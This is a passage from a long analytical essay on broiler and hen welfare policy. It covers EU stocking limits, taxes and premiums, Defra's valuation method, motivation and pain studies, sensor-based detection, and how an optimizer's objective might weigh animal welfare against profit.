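| Walking and room at least 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 18.8 |

With both minimums in place, the total rises from 14.1 to 18.8, while the operator's result, growth plus feed efficiency, falls by only 9%. Walking and room both end up exactly at their minimums. Any walking above 3 would use capacity that could go into growth, so the optimizer reduces it to 3. The same step appears in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, except that the minimum there is 0 and the law here raises it to 3. Whoever sets the minimum therefore determines the outcome, and if birds that score 3 are still in some pain, they will remain in pain.

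In the middle row of the table, the law sets a minimum for room but not for walking, so walking stays at zero. Real laws have many such gaps, because lawmakers can only limit what they have thought of and what an inspector can check.

### The European limits on crowding

The European Union's *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) set minimum rules for broilers. It requires at least six hours of darkness a day for most of a bird's life, dry litter and two inspections a day. The European Union measures stocking density by live weight and sets three steps:

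- Up to 33 kg per square metre is the general limit.
- Up to 39 kg is possible if the member state permits it and the farm documents its equipment and controls the climate. Ammonia, for example, must stay at or below 20 parts per million at the height of the birds' heads.
- Up to 42 kg is possible if the farm also has a clean inspection record, follows guides to good practice and has had low mortality in at least seven flocks in a row.

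A limit on stocking density changes the flock size only if it is below the most profitable density. In the invented shed of 2,400 square metres, the most profitable of the three flock sizes was 40,000 birds, which at 2.45 kg each is 40.8 kg per square metre. A cap of 42 kg per square metre would change nothing, a cap of 39 kg would remove about 1,800 birds, and a cap of 33 kg would remove about 7,700.

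The EU's limits on stocking density had an effect in the Netherlands, where densities had ranged from 45 to 50 kg per square metre, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2018). Across the EU, 34% of broilers were kept at up to 33 kg per square metre, 40% at between 34 and 39 kg, and 26% in the highest permitted density band. Germany and the United Kingdom refused to allow the highest densities, citing evidence that they could harm welfare.

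The directive limits weight rather than the number of birds, so a farm can hold more birds when they are small. Many farms take advantage of this by *thinning*, which means sending some of the flock to slaughter several days before the rest. Under a 39 kg limit, the invented shed has room for about 38,200 birds of 2.45 kg. A farmer who thins could start with 46,800 and stay within the limit. The flock would reach it at 2 kg per bird, when the farmer would send 8,600 to slaughter, and the remaining birds would reach it again at 2.45 kg.

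#### Survival as a stand-in for welfare

To qualify for 42 kg, a house must keep its mortality below

1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days

This comes to 3.1% for birds slaughtered at 35 days. The allowance grows with age, so the rule, unlike the efficiency factor, does not penalize a farm for raising birds more slowly. Mortality is also hard to dispute, since the official vet can compare the farm's figures with the number of birds that arrive for slaughter.

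But the mortality limit counts birds that the farmer kills out of mercy and leaves out lame birds that survive until slaughter. Suppose a flock of 40,000 is due for slaughter at 35 days and has already lost 1,200 birds, about 20 short of the limit. In the last week the farmer finds 100 birds that can hardly walk. The same directive requires her to treat such birds or kill them immediately if they are likely to suffer. If she kills them, the flock exceeds the limit, and unless she can show that the causes were beyond her control, she must keep the next seven flocks at a lower density. Going from 42 to 39 kg means producing 7,200 kg less chicken per flock, or roughly 20,000 fewer birds over the seven. She can avoid that loss by sending the lame birds to slaughter with the rest.

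The European Commission recognized this incentive and reported that keepers who might otherwise cull birds for welfare reasons may instead transport birds that are possibly unfit. It gave no figure for how often this happens. When flocks exceed the limit, the deaths often occur in the first week, and keepers blame the hatchery. Authorities accept this explanation without investigating hatcheries.

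Member states had more success with a measure the directive does not prescribe, which is scoring the burns that wet litter leaves on birds' feet. Inspectors can score these burns after slaughter, and neither catching nor transport alters them. By 2017, 15 countries had laws that linked bad scores to action against the farm. The Commission credits this scoring with the most systematic improvements in welfare, including better housing. It based that ranking on audits and a workshop rather than a comparison of birds before and after, so the ranking is a judgement. It is still plausible, because the easiest way for a farmer to improve the score is to keep the litter dry, which is good for the birds.

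#### Outside the directive

The directive exempts farms that keep only breeding stock, so it doesn't cover the hungry parent birds. It doesn't restrict fast-growing breeds either, although its preamble cites a scientific committee's conclusion that birds growing this fast don't have satisfactory welfare. *A Lifetime of Suffering*, a campaigning brief from Animal Law Europe, adds that farms don't have to provide anything to encourage the birds to be active, so most sheds are barren.

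Some limits are poorly enforced. Only a minority of countries had both set maximum gas concentrations for their inspectors and given the inspectors equipment to measure the gases. UA.News' *Denmark plans to ban fast-growing Ross 308 chickens* reports that a documentary with covert footage showed a Danish farm giving its chickens three hours of darkness instead of six to make them grow faster. A lighting computer would have a record of every hour, but inspectors have to ask for it.

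#### The revision in late 2026

The Commission originally promised new animal welfare laws by the end of 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns*. In July 2026 it committed to proposing revised rules for laying hens and broilers by the end of the year and for pigs in 2027. A draft leaked in November would give existing egg farms 12 years to abandon cages, end the routine killing of male chicks after five years, and set comparable welfare rules for imported poultry products, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*.

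The Commission planned to present its formal proposal on 9 December. Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026) cites the Spanish egg industry's estimate that Parliament and the member states would then need 12 to 18 months to agree on a law. The package could also require farms and slaughterhouses to record new welfare indicators. As of late November, the text could still change, the Commission had not announced a ban on any breed, and the 2007 density limits remained in force.

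### Replacing a limit with a price

A price can produce the same result as a limit. If the operator of the invented barn earned 0.47 for each unit of walking and each unit of room, the optimizer would choose 6.4 for growth and feed efficiency and 3 for walking and room, as it did under the law. The price of 0.47 equals what the operator loses in growth and feed efficiency by providing one more unit of walking when walking is at 3. The optimizer would provide less walking at a lower price and more at a higher one.

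A legal minimum and a price have different effects when circumstances change. If better equipment raises the barn's capacity from 100 to 120, walking and room stay at 3 under the legal minimum, and the operator takes the whole gain. Under the price, they rise to 3.3. If capacity instead falls to 80, they stay at 3 under the legal minimum but fall to 2.7 under the price. A limit therefore protects animals better when conditions worsen, while a price gives them a share of improvements, and a law can combine the two.

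In the invented shed with a choice of flock sizes, a tax or a premium could make 30,000 birds the most profitable number.

| Profit per batch | 30,000 birds | 40,000 birds | 48,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax or premium | £4,000 | £5,600 | £4,960 |
| Tax of 60p on each bird that walks badly | £2,200 | £2,000 | −£1,376 |
| Premium of 6p a bird, paid only at 30,000 | £5,800 | £5,600 | £4,960 |

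The tax works because the larger flock has twice as many birds that walk badly. It would apply to every farm and reward anything that improves walking, including changes of breed or lighting that no regulator had thought of. But somebody has to count the lame birds, and the farmer gains by hiding or killing them before the count. The premium requires only a count of birds placed, and farmers prefer it. But it protects only the birds whose buyers pay it, and it pays for space whether or not the birds walk better.

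### What a point of welfare is worth to shoppers

A government needs to put a monetary value on the harm to set a tax at the right level or decide whether a ban is worth its cost. *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (Bennett, Balcombe and Maggs, 2025) describes in detail a tool that Defra, Britain's environment and farming department, commissioned for this purpose.

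The tool has two parts. In one, 13 animal scientists score the lives of farm animals under a given policy, from 0 for extreme suffering to 100 for the best achievable welfare. They score 12 criteria, such as food, space and injury. They then see one another's scores anonymously, discuss them and score again. The combined score gives extra weight to the worst scores, because the panel thought that, for example, plenty of food cannot fully make up for constant pain.

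The other part was an online survey of 3,013 people who do most or all of their household's food shopping. Each answered 12 questions, choosing each time between no change and two alternatives that raised the scores of some animals and added between £1 and £10 to the weekly food bill. The researchers used these choices to estimate what a household would pay each year for each extra point. For broilers, the estimate was £4.56 for the step from 40 to 41 and about £2.95 for each point between 60 and 70.

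The national benefit is the figure per household multiplied by Britain's 28.4 million households. For pigs and hens, the totals include only the share of animals in crates or cages.

| Policy | Welfare score | Per household per year | National benefit per year | Per unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers: 38 to 30 kg per square metre | 39 to 47 | £35 | £997 million | 92p a bird |
| Hens: cages to barns | 32 to 44 | £53 | £315 million | 13p an egg |
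| Hens: cages to free range | 32 to 51 | £84 | £496 million | 20p an egg |
| Indoor pigs: no farrowing crates | 27 to 47 | £84 | £1,386 million | £2.52 a kg |
| Dairy cows: lameness cut to 5% | 43 to 56 | £59 | £1,664 million | 11p a litre |

Farrowing crates are metal enclosures that stop a sow from turning round. The broiler policy starts at 38 kg per square metre because that is the density under Red Tractor, the assurance scheme that covers most British broilers. The legal maximum is 39 kg.

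FarmingUK's *Higher welfare could protect farm incomes, research suggests* reports that the government used this work in its Animal Welfare Strategy for England, which proposes to phase out hen cages and farrowing crates. The government thus used a set of prices to argue for a limit. Farmers Weekly's *Shoppers would pay more for higher-welfare meat, study finds* reports that Defra itself pointed out that the figures show what shoppers would pay, not what higher welfare would cost to produce.

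The pig figure needs some caution because the survey never offered a score below 40, and 13 of the 20 points that pigs would gain lie below it. Much of the estimate therefore extends the curve beyond anything the respondents considered. The survey also described a law under which everyone would pay and every animal would benefit, whereas a shopper who chooses a more expensive chicken pays alone and helps a few birds. Someone could sincerely support the law and still buy the cheap chicken, so the survey is better evidence for regulation than for a premium that farmers could collect.

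#### Whose concern sets the price

Willingness to pay values an animal's suffering by how much it matters to people. Survey respondents were told that about 2 million dairy cows and 1 billion meat chickens were in use in Britain, both with a welfare score of 40. One more point of welfare was worth £5.18 a household for the cows and £4.56 for the chickens, or about £74 for each cow and 13p for each chicken. Meat chickens live for only five or six weeks, but even for a full year of chicken life the figure is little more than £1, so by this measure a point of welfare counts more than fifty times as much for a cow as for a chicken.

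Some of that gap might be justified if cows feel more than chickens do, but the respondents probably didn't weigh that. More likely, they put a similar sum on each kind of farm animal without dividing by the number of animals. If so, the method undervalues the animals people farm in the largest numbers.

Respondents were told that the welfare score accurately represented the animals' lives, whereas a shopper sees a picture on a packet. Bennett told FarmingUK that consumers lack the information to make informed decisions and that eight in ten want welfare scores on labels. The public will pay nothing to prevent a harm it hasn't been told about, however bad the harm is. *A method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (Bennett, Kehlbacher and Balcombe, 2012) argues that benefits go unrecognized unless someone values them. This is a fair defence of the method, since a rough figure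 for chickens helps them more in a government's accounts than a blank.

### What companies promise and what they do

Food companies can act as both regulator and customer by requiring a standard from their suppliers and paying for it. The main record of how far they do so is *The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare 2025 Report*, which Romanowicz, Amos and colleagues published in May 2026. It covers 149 large companies. According to Food Ingredients First's *Report flags gap between animal welfare pledges and action*, 135 of them received an E or an F on a scale from A to F for effects on animals, and none did better than a B.

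Of the 139 companies that use eggs, 96 had a target for going cage-free, but only 33 of those targets covered all products and countries, and only 17 companies had fully met theirs. Only four companies reported applying the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge that includes slower-growing breeds, to a substantial part of their supply.

These ratings depend on what companies disclose, so an F can mean that a company has done nothing or published nothing. Counting only finished pledges also hides partial progress. Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security* cites a separate tracker, run by the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, which put the average move to cage-free eggs at 79%. Moving out of a cage is a large change for a hen. The chicken pledge is a better test of whether a company will accept a lasting cost,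 and companies have a poor record on it. Nicky Amos, who runs the benchmark, blames the time it takes to change farms, the shortage of slower-growing birds and the difficulty of sustaining a price premium.

Like laws, voluntary pledges can leave some animals out. Defra notes that retailers' cage-free pledges typically cover laying hens, but not the young hens that will replace them or the birds that breed them. A supplier could keep those birds in cages without breaking the pledge.

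### Four principles for farm AI

Unlike these limits and prices, the four principles that Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose were designed for AI. They reject a ban on farm AI because nobody could draw a workable line between AI and ordinary computers, and they find general AI ethics codes too vague to restrain anyone. They offer their principles to start a discussion, and each principle has to work even when a company looks for the cheapest way to comply.

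The first proposed principle is that advances due to AI must not be a reason to raise maximum stocking densities or drive a shift towards cages. A rule about reasons is hard to enforce, because a company can always give another reason for adding birds. A fixed density limit would also prevent the increase, and an inspector could check it. European law already conflicts with the principle, since it lets farms go from 33 to 39 kg of birds per square metre if they control the climate well, and a good AI controller makes that easier. Clean air may well matter more to the birds than extra space, but farms could provide both. No single farm causes a market-wide shift towards cages, so only a government can prevent it, for instance by banning new cages.

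They also want companies to publish how many welfare problems their systems detect, what the problems are and what the companies do about them. This wouldn't require companies to treat any animals, but it could discourage neglect, because customers and voters can respond only to harm they know about. However, a company with a poor detector will publish better figures than one with a good detector. Publication would help much more if an independent vet examined a sample of the same animals and reported how many cases the system had missed.

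A third proposal would hold companies to account for problems that their systems detect but nobody investigates or treats, and would forbid them to lower a detector's sensitivity to reduce false alarms. Suppose the penalty is £2 for each lame bird left untreated. A company whose cameras find 500 such birds would owe £1,000, while a company without cameras would owe nothing, so the rule would discourage farms from buying cameras. The proposal also sets no minimum sensitivity, so a company could buy an insensitive detector to begin with. Lawmakers could close both gaps by requiring every large farm to monitor specified problems and catch a minimum share of real cases. Even then, a farm could respond to an alarm about a lame chicken by killing it, which may or may not be best for the bird.

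The last principle would let farmers keep making the decisions they make now. Compliance is fairly easy to check, because contracts and software settings show who can change a temperature or a lighting schedule. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch intend the principle to protect farmers' dignity. It protects animals only if the farmer cares about them more than the company does and can afford to act on that concern, which American growers' contracts make harder.

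### Whether strict rules move the harm abroad

Farmers object that a country with strict rules will import its chicken and eggs from places with weaker ones, so its farmers would lose their livelihoods without any benefit to animals. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch share part of this worry. They foresee a global race to the bottom on welfare, and note that China, a major force behind farm AI, has some of the world's weakest animal welfare laws.

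Whether a rule does net harm depends on how much production moves abroad and on the welfare of imported birds. In the British panel's scores, more space raises broilers from 39 to 47. If imported birds score 30, the average bird that British people eat is better off unless more than 47% of production moves abroad. If imported birds score 39, the same as British birds before the change, the average can't fall below its original level, however much production moves.

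The European Commission found that lower stocking densities under the 2007 directive had not harmed the competitiveness of the countries that chose them, and EU broiler production grew by 18.6% between 2009 and 2014, while the rules were coming into force. But demand for chicken was already rising and the rules were cheap for most countries, so a costlier change, such as a slower-growing breed, could turn out differently. The Spanish egg industry says ending cages would cost €2.3 billion in Spain alone. In a leaked draft, the Commission estimates that it would raise production costs by about 0.3 euro cents an egg. The industry's figure is upfront investment, which can be a serious problem for a farmer even if it adds little to the price of each egg.

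Another answer is to apply the same rules to imports. Danpo, a Danish chicken company, has said it would give up fast-growing breeds if the restrictions covered imported meat too. Campaigners quoted in Heute's *Wozu EU-Tierschutzreform, wenn es Ausnahmen geben soll?* argue that international trade rules allow this as long as domestic and foreign producers face the same requirements, without unjustified exemptions. They say the leaked EU draft contains such exemptions, and they want the import rules to cover every kind of egg and egg product. About a third of the eggs eaten in Germany come from abroad, and the makers of cakes, sauces and ready meals don't have to tell customers whether the hens lived in cages.

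## Measuring what matters to the animals

Import rules, labels and taxes all require someone to judge how well an animal has lived. So does an objective that gives welfare direct weight, because an optimizer can weigh only what it can estimate. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission's *Good Food Nation animal welfare indicators* defines welfare as an animal's mental and physical state as it experiences its surroundings. To put a number on that, a designer would need to know what each animal feels, how good or bad the feeling is and how long it lasts:

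welfare = sum, over all animals and feelings, of (how good or bad the feeling is × hours it lasts)

The sum makes sense only if fear, hunger and comfort can be measured on one scale, and if hours experienced by different animals can be added together. *Beyond ordinal scales* argues that economists need standard units of this kind for policy to reflect the number of animals it affects, but accepts that people can reasonably object to these units.

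Growth and survival can't replace this sum. *Semantic modelling of animal welfare explained*, which describes a way to score housing systems, sorts welfare measures into 12 categories, and productivity and survival are only two of them. A flock's efficiency factor can stay the same while its birds are in pain, and in the invented breeding flock the best index for growth even favoured birds that walked badly. Researchers have also found no convincing evidence that hens without nests or litter show physiological stress, so a farm's records may not show that hens want these things.

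### What animals choose

Hens' behaviour gives a much clearer hint of what matters to them. One test uses a locked door with a force sensor. A computer unlocks the door once a hen has pushed hard enough for long enough, so she must work to reach whatever is behind it. *The push-door for measuring motivation in hens* describes an early check of the method with food, in which less hungry hens took longer to do the required pushing.

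Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, trained 12 hens to push open a door. The door separated a home pen, which had food, water, litter and a perch, from a pen with an enclosed nest box. It opened after 10 newton-seconds of pushing, roughly the weight of a kilogram applied for one second. Each day a hen could push through to the nest pen 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before she laid. She then spent one to four hours there before she could push her way back.

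The hens worked faster for the nest as laying approached. At 40 minutes before laying, they worked about as fast as they did for the home pen after four hours without food, and at 20 minutes they worked faster than at any other point in the experiment. The home pen also held water, litter and a perch, so food was not the only reason to work for it, but four hours is a short fast for a bird that eats nothing overnight. A nest matters most to a hen in the hour or so before she lays, so a welfare term that gave it a fixed value all day would be inaccurate.

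Nine hens in an Italian experiment worked for access to the outdoors. Cartoni Mancinelli, Chiattelli and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the motivation of laying hens to outdoor space access*, fitted a one-way door with a 150 g weight and added 100 g every two days. No hen reached the feed once the door weighed 650 g, but hens opened a door of up to 750 g to go outside. The researchers also calculated how sensitive the hens were to the price:

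elasticity = percentage fall in visits ÷ percentage rise in door weight

If making a door 50% heavier reduces hens' visits by 10%, the elasticity of their demand is 0.2. A low elasticity means that the hens keep pushing as the door gets heavier. Their demand for the outdoors was less elastic than their demand for feed. This doesn't mean that the outdoors matters more to them than feed, because each hen received 90 g of feed every evening whether she pushed or not. The feed test also came first, so the hens had more practice with heavy doors when they worked for the outdoors. The heaviest door each hen pushed averaged 445 g, with no difference between the two rewards.

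#### Lame birds and painkillers

Demand tests reveal what animals want, while Danbury and colleagues used choice to look for pain. They gave lame and sound broilers the same two feeds, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen. The feeds were different colours, so a bird could learn which one brought relief. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and taste can't easily explain the difference because both groups had the same choice. In an initial study, the level of the drug in the birds' blood rose in proportion to how much they ate, and lame birds walked better on higher doses.

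A companion experiment, *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, timed birds over an obstacle course. Birds that were not lame took about 11 seconds with or without the drug. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without it and about 18 with it. Carprofen reduces inflammation, so it may have eased stiff joints as well as pain. In either case, a lame bird that seeks out the drug wants relief from pain or stiffness.

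The method gives much weaker evidence when animals don't choose the drug. *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* (Freire, Glatz and Hinch, 2008) tested carprofen on 80 young hens that had lost a third to a half of their beaks at one day old, and reported no pain relief. The hens may have felt no pain by then, may not have connected the medicated feed with relief, or may have had a kind of nerve pain that carprofen treats poorly.

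#### When choices mislead

An animal can want something that will harm it later. The parents of broiler chickens, for example, are hungry, but a controller that simply gave them whatever they worked hardest for would make many of them ill.

An animal's choices may also depend on its experience. A hen from a bare cage might not work for a nest because she has never seen one. Appleby and Cooper (1995), in *Nesting behaviour of hens*, tested this with 16 hens that had used nests and 16 that had not. To look for a nest, the hens, which were 122 mm wide on average, had to pass through a gap that ranged from 160 mm to 100 mm. Narrower gaps reduced the number of visits, but the inexperienced hens searched as persistently as the others, so hens can want a nest without ever having seen one. Nesting may be unusual because the urge comes before every egg, and a hen may well need to try an outdoor run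 before she values it.

Engineers who infer a person's goals from behaviour have the same difficulty. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, software watches what someone does and looks for the goals that would best explain it. A common model assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the option they value more:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

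Here β measures how consistently the chooser picks the better option. If a hen chooses a nest over food in 80% of trials, β times the difference in value must be 1.39. The difference is 1.39 if β is 1, but 2.77 if β is 0.5. We therefore can't tell from her choices alone whether she has a mild preference and chooses consistently or has a strong preference and chooses erratically. In 2018 the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general version of this, showing that even favouring simple explanations isn't enough to separate an agent's goals from its mistakes.

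An engineer can ask people whether they regret a choice. With a hen, an experimenter can instead have her repeat the choice when hungry and when full, and before and after she has tried the alternative, to see whether it changes. These tests take weeks of training, so designers can use them to decide what to provide in a barn but not to monitor how the birds are doing today.

### Counting hours in pain

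Wladimir Alonso, who defended farm AI in the forum discussion, and Cynthia Schuck-Paim developed a method that estimates how long and how badly animals suffer. It counts any bad feeling, including fear and hunger, as pain and sorts pain into four levels. Annoying pain doesn't disrupt an animal's day. Hurtful pain disrupts it, and Disabling pain prevents most activity and enjoyment. Many people would rather die than endure Excruciating pain, the fourth level.

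Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, from a think tank that tested the method, describes the steps. An analyst divides a problem such as lameness into stages, reviews the research and estimates how long each stage lasts. She then divides each stage among the levels of pain and estimates what share of animals have the problem:

hours at one level = share affected × sum over stages of (length of stage × share of stage at that level)

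In an invented example, lameness has an early stage of 100 waking hours, with Disabling pain for 10% of that time, and a late stage of 40 hours, with Disabling pain for 50%. A lame bird has 10 + 20 = 30 hours of Disabling pain. If 30% of birds go lame, the average across the flock is 9 hours per bird. In practice, the analyst gives a range for each input, and a computer draws thousands of values from these ranges to produce a range for the answer.

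The Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* applies the method to the pledge that includes slower-growing breeds. It compares a conventional broiler that reaches 2.5 kg in 42 days with one that takes 56. The totals in the table follow from the differences and percentage reductions that the institute publishes.

| Pain per bird, waking hours only | Conventional | Slower-growing | Reduction | Range of the reduction |
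|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 32 seconds | 7 seconds | 25 seconds | 5 to 45 seconds |
| Disabling | 50 hours | 17 hours | 33 hours | 13 to 53 hours |
| Hurtful | 329 hours | 250 hours | 79 hours | −99 to 260 hours |

The estimates suggest that the slower-growing bird suffers for less time even though it lives two weeks longer, because lameness and heart trouble affect fewer slow-growing birds and start later. But the range for Hurtful pain includes zero. If the least favourable ends of the Disabling and Hurtful ranges were both true, the slower-growing bird would have 13 fewer Disabling hours and 99 more Hurtful ones. Leaving aside the few seconds of Excruciating pain, it would then be better off only if a Disabling hour were at least 7.6 times as bad as a Hurtful one.

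Alonso and Hamilton acknowledge that the method can't yet combine the four levels into one measure of suffering, and they expect this to remain so for some time. A government can debate the four figures separately, but an optimizer needs a single number, so someone has to choose how much weight each level gets.

Hunger in the parent birds adds to the case for slower-growing breeds. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that a slower-growing mother would have 1,800 fewer hours of Disabling pain from hunger than a fast-growing one. If she has about 120 chicks, that is another 15 hours of pain avoided for each chicken that reaches slaughter. This reduction disappears if the farm raises a slower-growing cross whose mother comes from a fast-growing line.

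#### How much depends on the experts

The evidence behind the broiler figures is limited. The institute says nobody has published how many slower-growing birds on commercial farms have trouble walking, so it took its figures from experimental trials. Most on-farm research was done in northern Europe, often on farms that volunteered. The institute also left out several problems that are more common in fast-growing birds, such as infections and burned feet, so the true benefit may well be larger than it estimated.

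Rethink Priorities tested the part of the method that relies on judgement. Three animal welfare scientists who had never used the method redid four of the institute's estimates from the same research papers, without seeing its answers. Rethink Priorities then measured the overlap between two experts' ranges as a share of everything either range covered. For example, ranges of 10 to 20 hours and 15 to 30 hours share 5 hours out of 20, an overlap of 0.25. Excluding cases where everyone or all but one agreed, the average overlap was below 0.5, which suggests that the experts were overconfident.

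They agreed more about how severe the pain was in sudden events, such as a fatal electric shock at slaughter, than in long-lasting problems. Heat stress in slower-growing broilers was the hardest case. The institute's estimate for it was lower than the others and used milder levels of pain. That might reflect a bias towards the breeds the institute favours, but the institute was cautious in most of the other cases too. Independent experts would have to score the same problem in both breeds to settle this. Four estimates and three scientists are too few to show how unreliable the method is in general. The institute says it now combines the judgements of several experts.

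These doubts also apply to the newer work. A 2025 article in *Nature Food*, co-written by a scientist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, repeats the figure of 33 hours and compares it with costs. It estimates that each extra dollar per kilogram of meat would prevent 15 to 100 hours of intense pain. *The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle* (2026) extends the method to cattle, but counts only the discomfort of being too hot, not the illnesses heat can cause.

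Anyone who wanted to use these numbers in a barn controller would be tempted to automate the experts' part. Welfare Footprint Institute's *AI assisted tools* offers chatbots that draft such estimates, with a warning not to treat them as validated. Even a perfect estimate for the average broiler wouldn't show which shed has a problem on a given morning.

### Cameras and microphones

Sensors could supply that daily information, but as of 2025 and 2026 automatic pain detection remained largely experimental on farms. Sentient Media's *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* reports accuracy of roughly 60 to 80% for detecting acute pain in goats from their faces, and about 97% for pain in cattle, similar to trained vets. Chickens' small faces show less, so researchers also study their calls, blinks and gaze, and a few start-ups sell systems that analyse video or sound. *AI for One Welfare* (2025) warns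 that current welfare protocols have no validated indicators of feelings, and that human observers often disagree about the labels used to train the software, such as those for lameness or ear position. It also tested the general-purpose model GPT-4o on an easier task, judging from cropped pictures whether parts of a cow were clean. GPT-4o was right 71% of the time for hind legs and 52% for udders, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only eight pictures for each body part, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

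A highly accurate pain detector can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 cows in a herd of 1,000 are in pain, and the detector correctly classifies 97% of the cows in pain and 97% of the rest. It finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 29 cows that aren't in pain, so only about 40% of its alarms are real.

Leonie Bossert, an animal ethicist at the University of Vienna, and her co-author object that nobody needs machine learning to know that disease, poor housing and painful routine procedures hurt animals. They would rather spend the money on prevention. Their argument is persuasive for harms that affect a whole flock, such as crowding, but less so for a single cow with an infected foot, because knowing that infections hurt doesn't tell the farmer which cow has one.

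### How optimization corrupts the measure

Suppose a detector worked well and a company added its score to the objective. The company could improve the score by making the animals' lives better or by changing what the detector picks up, and it would have a reason to do whichever was cheaper. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone has a reason to push it in one direction.

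Breeding for low pain scores could produce hens that hide pain, even if nobody intends to cheat. A hen's pain score depends on how much pain she feels and how readily she shows it. Suppose genes influence both separately, and account for three times as much variation in showing pain as in feeling it. If a breeder keeps the hens with the lowest scores, three quarters of the fall in scores each generation comes from hens hiding pain better. Their descendants would be worse off in one respect, because a farmer walking through the shed would miss their pain too.

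A sensor's position can have a similar effect. A camera above a feeder would record too few lame birds, as the weighing pad in the Danish barn did. If 15% of a flock is lame and lame birds visit the feeder half as often as the others, only about 8% of the birds it records are lame. A company that compared several positions and kept the one with the best score would choose the position where the camera recorded the fewest lame birds, perhaps without knowing why it scored best.

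Averages hide the animals that are worst off. In one hypothetical flock, every bird has a gait score of 2. In another, three quarters of the birds score 1 and a quarter score 5, meaning they can't stand, yet the average is also 2. *Aggregating animal welfare indicators* raises this as an ethical question about Welfare Quality, a European assessment scheme that reduces up to 31 indicators to one of four categories. The paper argues that adding up welfare across animals lets gains for some make up for suffering in others, and that few people have asked whether this is acceptable.

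A company could instead count the birds that score 3 or worse. This would reveal the lame birds in the second flock, but it rewards the farm for moving a bird from 3 to 2 and not for moving one from 5 to 4. Averaging the squared scores avoids this problem. The first flock then averages 4 and the second 7, and a one-point improvement lowers the average most when it goes to the lamest birds.

No formula can correct for a sensor, such as a camera, that misses lame birds. The best protection is a second measure that the optimizer can't influence, such as a vet's lameness scores for birds from random places in the shed. If the camera's score improves for several flocks while the vet's stays the same, the company has been improving the camera's score without reducing lameness.

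### Blind chickens and conservation of welfare

An optimizer might also actually reduce suffering, by changing the animals so that a bad barn bothers them less. The philosopher Paul Thompson discussed such a case in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* in 2008. Chickens that are blind because of a genetic mutation appear to mind crowding less than sighted birds and to peck one another less. If welfare is all that matters, a farm that intends to crowd its hens should apparently switch to blind ones. Thompson thought that most people would find this repugnant, and that it was hard to say why.

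None of the measures above would rule out changing the hen instead of the barn. If blind hens do suffer less, they spend fewer hours in pain and a detector would find less suffering. Bernard Rollin considered a similar case, a hen with no urge to nest. She would not push a door to reach a nest, and she would lose nothing she wanted. Rollin thought it better to change the barn, but he did not think changing the hen was wrong in itself if she ended up happier.

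His test for such changes was the *principle of conservation of welfare*, which holds that genetically engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would have been without the change. In *Ethics views on animal science and animal production*, Gremmen (2020) summarizes the philosopher Adam Shriver's argument that the principle should become law for livestock. Shriver thinks leaving it to companies would be wrong and would damage public trust in them.

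If the principle had also covered ordinary breeding, it might have stopped selection for faster growth in broilers decades ago, because their parents have needed harsher feed restriction as their growth potential has risen. But if it applied only from now on, it would set a low standard, accepting any new bird that suffers no more than today's fast-growing broiler.

The test also leaves open which barn to use for the comparison. Suppose a sighted hen has a suffering score of 10 in a roomy barn and 20 in a crowded one, while a blind hen scores 12 in the crowded barn. The blind hen passes if compared with a sighted hen in the crowded barn, but fails if compared with one in the roomy barn. Under the crowded-barn comparison, a company could add more blind hens until each scored 18 and still pass. A strict version would compare the new animal in its intended housing with the old animal in good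 housing.

Gremmen reports Bernice Bovenkerk's observation that many people object morally to modifying animals even when it doesn't reduce the animals' welfare. Their reasons concern what makes a good life and what it means to be a good person. Bovenkerk accepts that people disagree deeply about these questions, which makes them a difficult basis for law, but she thinks ignoring them discards values that many people hold.

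Some of the unease about blind hens may still be about welfare. Blindness takes away whatever a hen enjoys through sight, and an objective that counts only pain omits that loss. *The Welfare Footprint Framework*, from the Welfare Footprint Institute, also measures time in pleasant states. An objective that counted pleasure too would rank a sighted hen in a good barn above a bird that feels almost nothing. It might still rank the numb bird above a sighted hen in a bad barn, and those are the only two options if the company refuses to pay for the good barn.

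A welfare term based on pain alone would reward a breeding company for producing birds that feel less of everything. To prevent that, someone would have to add a constraint on which of a bird's capacities the company may remove. A ventilation controller doesn't raise this problem because it can't alter a bird's genes.

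## Weighing animals' interests against human ones

Suppose researchers could measure each animal's welfare, pleasure as well as pain, and nobody could corrupt the measure. A designer could then write the objective as

objective = profit + w × welfare

where w is the direct weight, meaning the profit that the system will give up for one more unit of welfare. In the invented barn, growth and feed efficiency can stand for profit, and walking and room for welfare. The optimizer then maximizes A + B + w(C + D) within the same limit as before.

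| Direct weight w | Growth and feed efficiency (each) | Walking and room (each) | Operator's result (A + B) | Total of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 19.0 |

If the software gave the birds' welfare a weight of 0.1, the company could truthfully advertise that it values welfare for its own sake. But the birds would get 0.7 for walking and room, compared with 5 under equal weights, and the operator would lose only half a percent. At a weight of 2, the total falls again because the loss in growth and feed efficiency is larger than the birds' gain.

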